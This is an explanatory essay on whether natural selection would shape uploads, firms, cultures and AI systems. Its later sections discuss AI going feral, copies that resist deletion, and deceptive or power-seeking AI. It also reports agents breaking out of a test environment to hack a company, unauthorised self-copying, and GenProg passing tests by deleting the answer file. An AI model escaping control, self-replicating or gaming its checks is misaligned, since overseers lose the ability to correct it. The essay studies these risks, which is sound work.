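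Competition would change what uploads want as well as what they earn. Uploads who value life even when it is hard would accept the lowest pay and make the most copies, and lenders would seek them out as the borrowers most likely to repay. Hanson expects the winners to give up "frills" that don't pay for themselves in the long run. He doesn't expect them to be as poor as possible or to copy themselves recklessly, because a lineage that spends everything on copies soon falls behind one that also invests in skills.

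Caplan wrote on Econlib that Malthus's theory has been "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans but would apply to minds that people can copy like software. It would apply to those who live on their wages. Total wealth would rise, so people who owned land or shares could stop working and still get richer. Caplan summed up Hanson's forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon thought population growth tends to make people better off. The research group Epoch AI has made a similar argument about AI workers. It expects land and energy to become the limiting resources once technological progress slows, and human wages could then fall below what people need to live.

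Wei Dai, in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, lists six ways incomes might stay higher. A world government might limit population, or well-defended countries might limit their own. Countries that build machines instead of raising more people might grow stronger than those that don't. Economic growth might have no physical limit, ideas that discourage childbearing might keep spreading, or wars and epidemics might hold numbers down. Hanson replied that his forecast was about the median person in the world, so a few prosperous, well-defended countries would not refute it. He also asked why an idea couldn't spread by encouraging its believers to have children. That is a fair answer on childbearing, but Dai is still right that a forecaster who rules out every exception he can think of may have missed one.

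Even if incomes fall to subsistence, poverty alone need not remove what people value. Foragers lived near subsistence for most of human history, and they danced and told stories. But a worker with no income to spare who spends an hour singing can make fewer copies of herself, unless the singing helps her in some other way.

### How long a takeover takes

Small reproductive disadvantages compound over generations. Suppose agents who never sing leave 1% more copies per generation than agents who do. The ratio of non-singers to singers then grows by 1% each generation. For non-singers to go from one in a million to half the population, that ratio has to grow a millionfold, which takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01), or about 1,390, generations.

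| Advantage per generation | Generations needed | At 25 years a generation | At one generation a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,820 | 346,000 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 1,390 | 35,000 years | 3.8 years |
| 10% | 145 | 3,600 years | 5 months |

The change would be hard to notice for most of that time. With a 1% advantage and daily generations, non-singers would make up only one in a thousand of the population after almost two years. They would reach 1% after two and a half years, and half the population fifteen months later.

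The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same and that the copies of non-singers never return to singing. It also leaves out chance. A type that starts as a single individual with a 1% advantage dies out by chance about 98% of the time, though a large population would produce many such individuals.

The assumption of daily generations matters more. If singers reinvest a little less, so that their wealth and numbers grow 1% a year more slowly, the takeover takes about 1,390 years, no matter how quickly anyone can make a copy. It takes under four years only if singers make 1% fewer copies every day.

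### Art and play as signals

Foragers' songs and dances suggest that competition could also preserve some things people value. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens do well to choose their mates by it. Biologists call this a costly signal, which others can trust because it is hard to fake. Jokes, poems and parties may work similarly, by advertising wit, health, wealth or good allies. If future agents also have to impress one another, they might keep art and play, and perhaps even consciousness, for that reason.

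Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, much of the display in nature serves to win mates, and uploads could copy themselves without mates. Second, uploads might have easier ways to prove their qualities. A bank already relies on account statements and property deeds more than on a customer's expensive watch, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. Third, many extravagant signals have no value in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, for example, rival chiefs had great quantities of their own wealth destroyed. Bostrom writes that future signals might be like the nightingale's song or more like a toad's croak, so they might not be beautiful either.

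An upload would still have to win over lenders, employers and allies, so the lack of mates is not a strong objection. Auditing is a stronger objection, since it could replace display for all of these purposes. Uploads might also welcome auditing. Hanson thinks they may control their faces so well that a smile would no longer prove anything. But auditors can check only what they know how to look for, and judging a mind's wit or loyalty from its inner workings may be much harder than checking a bank balance.

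Hanson and Dai disagreed about how much signalling would survive. Hanson expected some even at subsistence, but far less than 99% of spending. Dai asked how he could be sure it would not be more than half. Neither had a way to calculate the share, and even if it were high, the money could go on either songs or potlatches.

### Dying out and shrinking

Others could outcompete eudaemonic agents in two senses. Eudaemonic agents may lose their resources and die out, as a species often does when a more efficient rival moves in. Or their numbers may stay the same while others multiply, so that they become a smaller share of the population. For example, ten billion people who keep their homes and their way of life would make up 0.001% of a population of a quadrillion.

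Bostrom doubts that such a minority would be safe for long, since more powerful neighbours might take its property by force or by getting laws changed in their favour. Even if it were safe, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the other agents would spread "like a ravaging fire" and use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

Bostrom grants later in the same paper that eudaemonic agents could be better off even with a small share of resources, because machines that feel nothing might produce so much that everyone else gained. Suppose eudaemonic agents would have held 100 units of resources on their own, but instead hold 150 in an economy of 10,000. Their share has fallen from 100% to 1.5%, yet they are better off. The loss he describes occurs only if they end up with less than they could otherwise have had.

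How bad that loss is depends on one's ethics. Someone who thinks we should bring about as much good as possible would see a galaxy full of unfeeling machines as an enormous waste. Someone who cares only about how well actual people's lives go may find no one worse off in the outsourcers' world, where the majority feels nothing. But if the majority are conscious workers whose work makes them miserable, a small contented minority lives alongside suffering on a vast scale, and people who care only about actual lives have as much reason as anyone to object.

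## Is selection strong enough on firms, cultures and ideas to do this?

Bostrom's scenarios assume that competition lasts long enough, and that copies stay similar enough to their originals, for small advantages to add up. Some people think this is bound to happen. The technologist Perry Metzger wrote that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics.

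In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and reasoning, uses the Price equation to argue that selection can build complex things only under demanding conditions. Individuals must differ substantially in their traits and in how many copies they leave, and the traits must keep affecting the number of copies. Copying must be faithful over many generations, and new individuals must often replace a large part of the population.

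Firms compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new firms. But much of a firm's character comes from the people who run it, and a spin-off can't copy those people. Suppose each round of competition raises some useful trait by one unit, and spin-offs keep half of their parents' gains. The total gain then never exceeds two units. If spin-offs kept 99%, it could approach 100. DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so genetic gains can accumulate for millions of generations. Yudkowsky calculated that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread. Even if firms copied themselves perfectly, he thought they would have had ten generations at most.

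Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the firms we see are better run than the average firm ever founded. Yudkowsky compared this to the night sky. Stars that explode soon after they form are less likely to be there when we look up, but long-lived stars don't pass on their longevity, so we wouldn't expect stars to evolve complex mechanisms for burning longer.

Yudkowsky also compared how much information selection and designers contribute. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If half of all firms fail, a firm's survival supplies one bit, and if nine in ten fail, it supplies 3.3. A complex feature of a firm, such as its system for moving goods between warehouses, may take hundreds of bits to specify. Managers and engineers supply nearly all of them, and bankruptcy adds a few. In biology, mutations are random, so selection has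 to supply all the bits, which takes a very long time. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a companion post, he wrote that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while evolution may need a thousand generations for each step.

Self-copying machines might fail a different condition, because they might vary too little. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, suggested encrypting each machine's instructions so that changing one bit would turn the whole set into nonsense. The machines would then copy themselves accurately, with hardly any variation. Some assembly errors might still pass from one machine to the next, but Yudkowsky expected their effects to be tiny. He imagined an error that cut a machine's copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. Starting at one in a million, machines with that error would need about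 two billion doublings to become half the population. A single machine with the mass of a bacterium would need only about 132 doublings to use up the Earth. Yudkowsky found this frightening because the machines would destroy everything and then never evolve into anything more interesting.

Readers disputed both examples in the comments below the post. One doubted that people would encrypt the instructions, since decrypting them takes effort and a machine that can't change can't adapt to new attackers. Another cited the economist Eric Beinhocker, who argued in *The Origin of Wealth* that competition selects business plans. On that view, the plans replicate and firms only carry them out, so a plan can spread widely without any firm having offspring. But people copy plans loosely, and they often fail to copy good ones. A third reader pointed out that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical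 quality control, although W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it for half a century. A commenter on *The UFAI among us* noted that firms can also grow instead of reproducing and take ideas from any rival, so it is hard to say which firm descends from which.

### What a little selection can do

Another reader of Yudkowsky's post agreed that his conditions might be necessary for complex structures, but replied that selection can have dramatic results without building any. In the reader's first example, engineers release tiny machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. An error disables the circuit in one machine, and its descendants never stop copying. The error created nothing complex, and one step of selection was enough. The second example came from Hanson, who had described colonists spreading through space and burning up resources as they go. If a few of the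 first colonists are of the most wasteful, fastest-moving kind, that kind will eventually dominate the frontier.

This is a good reply, because choosing among existing types takes little selection. Raising a type from one in a million to nearly the whole population takes about 20 bits, which is enough to pick one existing kind of mind from a million, though far too few to design a mind. If the rare type leaves ten times as many copies as the others, it makes up half the population after six rounds.

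Bostrom's scenarios need only this kind of sorting, because people willing to give up leisure already exist and engineers would design the modules. Yudkowsky's objection still partly applies, because even sorting requires copies that resemble their originals and an advantage that lasts. If the advantage is 1% instead of tenfold, the same rise takes well over a thousand generations, far more than any firm has had. People who can design a worker without a love of music can also design one with it, and if they keep doing so, the result is the kind of transmission change that can outweigh selection.

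### Degrees of Darwinism

If selection can sort firms but can't build them, it makes little sense to ask simply whether firms evolve. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, treats the question as one of degree. He places populations in what he calls Darwinian spaces, diagrams whose axes are the features that make selection powerful. His best-known diagram is a cube with three axes:

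- Fidelity of heredity is how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- Dependence on intrinsic character is how far differences in reproduction come from what individuals are like inside. A deer that outruns wolves owes its success to its legs, while one that happens to live where there are no wolves owes it to its location.
- Continuity is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, an imaginary map on which each point is a combination of traits and its height is that combination's fitness. On a smooth landscape, small changes in traits make small differences to fitness, so a population can climb step by step. On a rugged one, nearly every step leads off a cliff.

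Populations that score high on all three lie in one corner of the cube, where selection can produce new and complex adaptations. Populations further from that corner are marginal cases. The ratings below are rough, and several are debatable.

| | Fidelity | Dependence on inner traits | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Very high | High | Fairly high |
| Firm | Low | Moderate | Mixed |
| Religion | High for texts, lower for beliefs | Moderate | Mixed |
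| Computer virus | Nearly perfect | Moderate | Very low |

A restaurant chain that opens each branch from the same manual copies itself far more faithfully than a law firm whose partners leave to start another. Changing a menu slightly usually changes profits slightly, but some changes, such as buying a new machine and training staff to use it, raise profits only when a firm makes them together.

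Followers of a religion can copy its scriptures word for word for centuries while their understanding of the text changes. A religion's success also depends on much besides its teachings. Christianity gained greatly when the emperor Constantine adopted it in the fourth century, and a different emperor might have chosen otherwise.

A computer virus copies itself even more accurately than a bacterium does, and its spread depends partly on its own code and partly on how many machines have the flaw it exploits. But a random change to a program usually breaks it, so viruses have improved mainly because people wrote better ones. They are therefore a marginal example of selection building anything new, but because a virus can spread around the world in days, they are an excellent example of the sorting that Yudkowsky's critic described.

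### Whether people copy ideas

In the last chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins proposed that tunes, catchphrases and beliefs are replicators too, and called them "memes". The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Susan Blackmore developed this into memetics, a theory of culture in which a meme may spread because it is good at spreading, whether or not it helps the people who carry it. Dennett compared some ideas to the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing sheep is likely to eat both. If they are right, people's values could lose out to catchier ones within a single lifetime, without anyone having fewer children. Dawkins was more hopeful. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* quotes his claim that humans alone can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators".

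The anthropologist Dan Sperber denies that most ideas are replicators. In *An Epidemiology of Representations*, he said that communication is "not a xerox machine copying contents from one mind to another". In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argued that one thing is a copy of another only if the original causes the copy, the two are alike, and the copy gets the information that makes them alike from the original. Contagious laughter fails the third condition. One person's laugh sets off another's and the two sound similar, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

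Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, argue that people reconstruct much of culture rather than copy it. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog", but she has to infer its meaning from a few examples, working out that it covers poodles and terriers and excludes cats. A student copying notes from a board corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking. An experienced cook adjusts a new recipe to his own taste before making it for the first time.

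Traditions would not last if everyone changed them at random, but people often change them in the same direction. Children learning the word "red" hear it applied to many shades, and because human eyes work alike, they settle on nearly the same typical red. Eyesight doesn't guide people in this way for words like "crimson", and they disagree more about what those words mean. Claidière and colleagues call the forms on which people converge "attractors". Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) go further in *Culture without copying or selection*, arguing that this convergence can create and maintain a tradition by itself.

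Nettle simulated how songs change as singers learn them from one another. In each of 20 generations, 1,000 singers each learned from five singers of the previous generation. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them accurately on average. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot some of the harder passages. In the third, they preferred teachers with complex songs, but forgetting removed more complexity than this preference added. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs look almost the same, even though selection favored complexity in the third. So we can't conclude from a steady change in a culture that selection caused it.

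Minds that keep recreating an activity can offset selection against it, which is partly reassuring for anyone who hopes that people will go on singing or falling in love. But the activities and attitudes that minds tend to recreate are not always good, and fear of strangers may be as easy to recreate as a lullaby. The protection also lasts only as long as minds keep the same dispositions, which no one could count on if people could edit minds.

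Sperber's objection also applies less to some kinds of culture than to others. Facebook users could copy and paste the health-care text, so most copies were exact. Computers have made parts of culture much more like genes. A copied mind would be even more like genes, since its memories and habits would be copied too.

### Competition between groups

Groups of people may undergo selection too. If a society whose members help one another grows, wins wars or attracts imitators, its norms can spread even when helping is costly to the helper. Anthropologists call this cultural group selection. It can work only if groups differ. Researchers measure the difference with F_ST, the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups. If 30% of one group accept a norm and 70% of another group of the same size do, F_ST for that norm is 0.2²/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.16.

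*Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) describes a simple model of altruism. Every member of a group gains b times the share of altruists in it, and each altruist loses c. By the Price equation, selection on altruism is proportional to b times the variation between groups, minus c times the total variation. Altruism therefore spreads only if b × F_ST is greater than c, where F_ST is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. If F_ST is 0.002, b must be more than 500 times c, compared with more than five times c if F_ST is 0.2.

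Those two figures are roughly what researchers find for genes and for culture. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) surveyed 759 people from nine clans in northern Kenya. The clans belong to four ethnic groups of herders, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture and water and raid one another's cattle. Participants said whether they agreed with 49 norms. F_ST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups. A genetic study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found no F_ST above 0.002.

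Participants then judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. For some participants the stranger came from the character's own clan, and for others from another clan or another ethnic group. Participants approved less of cooperation with strangers from culturally more distant groups. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a participant would endorse cooperation. The theory predicts this, because competition between groups should favour norms of helping people who share one's culture.

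The evidence is indirect, since the researchers did not observe any group growing or dying out because of its norms. Cultural and geographic distance were also closely correlated (0.93), which makes their effects hard to separate. Handley and Mathew point out that norms about raiding were less tied to geography and predicted cooperation best. But people may simply prefer to help those who resemble them, whatever the reason. The Rendille were an exception. They approved of cooperating with the Samburu more than with another Rendille clan, perhaps because they are few and need a powerful neighbour's friendship. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have chosen that norm after deliberating, which would be design rather than selection.

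Even where group selection works, it has mixed results. Turkana norms discourage stealing cattle from other Turkana, who number nearly a million, but encourage raids on everyone else. In one Turkana area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, but the raids continue.

Group selection is also slow. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea broke up or died out to estimate that it would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single beneficial trait. Competition can change behaviour inside firms sooner. One study found that stronger competition between firms increased cooperation within them, which Handley and Mathew consider the most direct evidence for cultural group selection.

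### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson thinks selection among whole cultures has recently become much weaker, and that this is dangerous. He has written more than twenty blog posts on culture since "Beware Cultural Drift" in April 2024, and lists them in *My Culture Posts*. Hanson (2025), in *Our Big Oops*, compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver steers quickly enough for its speed and the road's bends. Three hundred years ago, he writes, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly. War, famine and disease often destroyed the ones that worked badly, and their neighbours took over. Since then, most have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one worldwide elite culture. He argues that because of peace and wealth, "cultures hardly ever die anymore", while activists change norms faster than before.

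He doesn't think selection has weakened everywhere. A firm can try a new technology alone, and competition still selects among such experiments. He worries about norms that no one can easily change alone, such as those about marriage, schooling or when to have children. *Culture-Oriented History* argues that if a well-adapted culture changes more or less at random, most of the changes will make it less well adapted. He regards falling birth rates as the clearest symptom of this problem. The world's population and economy would shrink, innovation would stop, and small religious groups with large families would inherit the world. There are about 400,000 Amish, for example, and if they kept doubling every twenty years, there would be about 13 billion in 300 years.

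*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts his forecast of collapse. Hanson relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a shrinking population produces fewer new ideas, but Jones wrote that his results were not a forecast. Boyd thinks universities and laboratories have made invention less dependent on the number of people. Hutterite families have also shrunk so much that three centuries of steady doubling seems unlikely. Selection can also act on norms without cultures dying, because people can adopt a neighbour's norms when they seem to work better. Hanson grants that people still copy the successful, but he thinks their ideas of success have drifted too.

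*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks for whom drift is a problem, since selection would be working normally if the Amish replaced today's liberal societies. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would disappear with it, just as Romans who loved Rome had reason to prevent its fall. That is a good reason to care, but preserving what people value is a different standard from adaptation, and the two can conflict. Hanson suggests that rich societies are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war, religion and fertility. Many people would count several of these changes as progress, even if they lead to fewer descendants.

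Weak selection may have allowed those gains, but it does nothing to protect them. Suppose singers leave as many copies as everyone else, but 2% of their copies give up singing in each round and no one else takes it up. Half of the singing is gone after about 34 rounds, although selection never acted against it. Chance can also eliminate a habit, though more slowly. If copying is perfect and the habit brings no advantage or disadvantage, a habit shared by 20% of a population has an 80% chance of eventually dying out. With many separate cultures, a habit that one loses can survive in another and spread back, but in a single world culture someone would have to invent it again.

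## Are AI systems under this kind of selection?

Selection has a limited effect on firms and customs because people copy them imprecisely, but engineers can copy an AI system exactly and make as many copies as they have computers to run. They also change these systems constantly and keep the versions that do well. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether this resembles the natural selection that produced wolves and viruses or the breeding that produced dogs.

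The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that warnings about AI overpowering people usually rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and seek dominance. Most of these warnings don't mention evolution. The evolutionary argument, which doesn't need that idea, is that systems that preserve and spread themselves will become common because they leave more copies, whatever their makers built them to do.

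### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known version of the evolutionary argument in 2023, starting from Lewontin's three conditions. Many different AI systems exist. Some do better than others, so people use them more. Developers base new systems on the successful ones, so the new systems resemble them. Hendrycks concluded that natural selection applies to AI, and he expected it to produce selfishness, as it often does among animals.

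In his account, competition among companies and armies selects which AI systems spread. A firm that lets an AI system run its affairs with little supervision may beat a more careful rival, and a general may fear that the enemy's machines will decide faster. Systems that deceive people or gain power could spread this way even if nobody wanted those traits.

Evolution also produces kindness, mostly towards relatives or those who may return the favour. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, Hendrycks thought these conditions were unlikely to hold for AI systems that surpass people in every kind of thinking. Such systems would not be our relatives, and they might gain little from our help. They could also go through generations much faster than any living thing. Hendrycks didn't consider the outcome inevitable. He proposed designing the systems' motives carefully, limiting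 what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

### Domestication

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that Hendrycks had switched between two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's three conditions can hold even when a person decides which individuals reproduce. Breeding only the gentlest dogs, for example, meets all three and produces gentler dogs. Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness, however, needs blind selection, in which nobody decides.

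Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed by themselves have gone feral, and natural selection acts on them again. AI systems are domesticated by this test because, although they now help design their successors, people still decide which designs to run and release.

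Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Those systems would be domesticated too, because the army would control their reproduction.

A clever system might work out which traits its designers want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a selfish reason to pretend is already selfish, so the pretence can't explain how it became selfish. For selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply about where selfishness comes from, but it depends on designers noticing the selfishness as it builds up.

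They accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion, that the danger would be grave if highly intelligent AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computers and money. Even then, selection might not be blind, because such systems could plan their own evolution as breeders do.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", their term for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios. Breeders set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. This is close to the distinction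 between domestication and ferality, but the three scientists are less confident that AI will stay under breeders' control.

Their evidence comes partly from digital evolution. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer full of programs that copy themselves. Ray treated processor time as the programs' energy, and memory as their material. Tens of thousands of kinds evolved from one ancestor. Some were parasites, short programs that had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. The programs couldn't escape, because their machine language worked only on the simulated computer.

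Tierra shows that cheating can evolve without intelligence or intent. It is weaker evidence that cheating will evolve in every digital ecosystem. *Creativity in Evolution* attributes the parasites to specific features of Tierra's design and the ancestor's code that made parasitism very easy to evolve.

Breeding can go wrong as well. adaptivesoftware's *The artificial life lesson* describes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment the test penalised lists that were out of order, and GenProg evolved a program that returned an empty list. In another, the test compared output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg evolved a program that deleted the file. When a test limited processor use, the winning program slept forever. Unlike Ray, who had given Tierra's programs no goal, GenProg's users had set one but measured it badly.

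Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests it on two sets of programming problems. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding because people chose the tests. He is right that people set the criterion there, since an agent's chance of leaving descendants depends largely on its test scores.

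They also disagree about how borrowing affects selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that when developers share improvements across unrelated systems, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection becomes less powerful. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that the April paper treats borrowing as a way to evolve faster, since an AI system might find and add whatever code it needed to survive. Evidence from bacteria supports the April paper's view, because bacteria take genes from distant lineages and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. The case for calling AI domesticated therefore depends mainly on who does the selecting.

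### Imperfect containment

If AI systems did go feral, attempts to remove them would also select among them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any imperfect control will favour the systems that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The systems need not be highly intelligent. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about their paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

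Suppose a billion copies of a program are loose, and one in a million is resistant to deletion. Each sweep by defenders deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. Resistant copies make up 11% of the survivors after three sweeps and 86% after four.

But after those four sweeps only about 70 copies remain, if none has multiplied between sweeps. A few more sweeps would probably eliminate them. The resistant type survives in the long run only if it at least doubles its numbers between sweeps, or if a still more resistant type appears. Control can succeed without being perfect if it removes copies faster than the survivors replace them, just as health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone.

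Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because most computer viruses don't improve unless people rewrite them. A parasite can also be much deadlier when it is new to its hosts. For example, a fungus that people carried around the world has wiped out dozens of amphibian species. Boudry notes that humans drove large animals extinct too, but he expects feral AI to face competition from domesticated AI.

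### Many breeders or an ecology

Anyone can download an open-weight model, an AI system whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. Hobbyists, companies and criminals can then copy and change it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds users' attention, and an attacker for whatever breaks into computers.

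Boudry answers that selection is still breeding when many people do it. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the crops and dogs of medieval Europe. He thinks variety among breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish and domineering. If someone selects an AI system for being addictive, Boudry blames that person, as he would blame a tobacco company for designing addictive cigarettes.

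This is a good argument against calling the process blind, but it doesn't show that breeders get what they value. A platform that rewards attention may give its users what they click on but make them worse off by their own considered judgement. Competition can also push every firm towards a result none of them wants, as Hendrycks feared and Boudry and Friederich accept. Dividing control among more breeders reduces the harm a single bad one can do, but also makes it harder for any of them to stop a trend they all dislike.

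### Breeding for intelligence

Animal breeders mostly selected for traits that don't help an animal escape, such as milk yield or coat colour. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this closes "the very gap that enables human control".

Boudry replies that ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Chess computers have improved for decades and now easily beat every human player, but they are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

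The chess example is weak because skill at chess doesn't help a system get out of a computer, whereas skill at finding software flaws is useful to customers and can also help a system get past a barrier. People can also lose control of a system that has no wish to survive. In a comment on Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?*, a reader cited a recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reader argued that this took no malice, only great skill at the task the agents were pursuing.

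Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer a short version of Boudry's case in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even breeding can fail, because testers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare disasters. If a system fails once in a million runs, 10,000 test runs have only a 1% chance of revealing the failure. If people use the system ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

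Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but says breeders have always judged animals by what they could see. For thousands of years they bred dogs without knowing any genetics. However, a hidden flaw in an AI system is present in every copy, so it can endanger many more people than the few near a flawed dog.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help these systems gain the ability to copy themselves. Boudry thinks today's language models only appear to deceive, because they continue the kinds of stories people write. A moth with false eyes on its wings spreads its genes if the trick works, but in his view, fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies.

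That is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he argued that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain models that deceive. If a company's response to what it sees affects the next model's traits, then deception it doesn't see can affect them too.

### How near the danger is

All three scientists agree with Boudry that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. Boudry's main objection is that they exaggerate how close it is. In reply, Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission, while granting that evolution did not produce this ability. An ecosystem also needs the copies to vary, pass on their differences, and compete for many generations outside anyone's control.

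The April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant people had known how such diseases could emerge and could have regulated the risks more strictly. The comparison therefore supports acting early but provides little evidence of how near the danger is.

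They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they want to base policy on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that caution can do harm too. He blames caution for air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented and for blindness that genetically modified rice could have prevented. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may justify a stricter rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Both sides therefore support the ban, but they disagree about how urgent it is.

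A regulator would still need to know when breeding is turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system, together with the tools and memory around it, for five things:

- It can copy itself or start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, code or tools carry over to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or rewriting its own code.
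- Rewards, markets or attempts to shut it down make some versions more successful than others.
- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser, a cloud account or a robot.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent, as dog breeders do. They would bar the release of agents that can rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and require shutdown tests before release. These rules are easier to check than a general warning. But Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much, and many ordinary AI agents already have some memory and a web browser.

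### AI systems that design their successors

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris has worked out what selection would do if AI systems designed their own successors while people kept control of the computers. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, which depend on its code. People decide how much computing power each program's successors get, and that amount is the program's fitness. The population changes from one generation to the next according to

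y(t + 1) = QF y(t)

Here y(t) lists how much of each program exists in generation t. F multiplies each amount by the program's fitness, and Q divides the result among the successors that the program proposes. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but a program in this model can differ greatly from its parent, and no lineage returns to an earlier program.

In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise. If each program proposes only one successor, and each successor is less fit than its parent, average fitness falls and can approach zero. People control how much each program multiplies, but they can't select a good design that no program has proposed.

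A program's long-run success depends on the fitness of its descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times the size of B's. After three generations, B's line is ahead by 4 to 3, and after ten it makes up 99.4% of the two combined. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor per generation its "lineage exponent", which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

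He then asks what would guarantee high fitness. One of his conditions, η-locking, requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy is as fit as the original and produces only copies like itself, so later failures can't undo the fitness the lineage has already reached.

| Assumption | Fitness in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | May rise, fall towards zero or keep fluctuating |
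| Every program has at least a chance η of a successor as fit as itself | May keep fluctuating, but its long-run geometric average is at least η times the best reachable fitness |
| η-locking, and fitness has an upper limit | Nearly all programs come close to the best reachable fitness |
| η-locking, and fitness has no upper limit | Average fitness repeatedly reaches new heights, but many programs may have a fitness of zero |

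The guarantee in the second row can be weak. If η is 10%, the geometric average could be as low as a tenth of the best reachable fitness.

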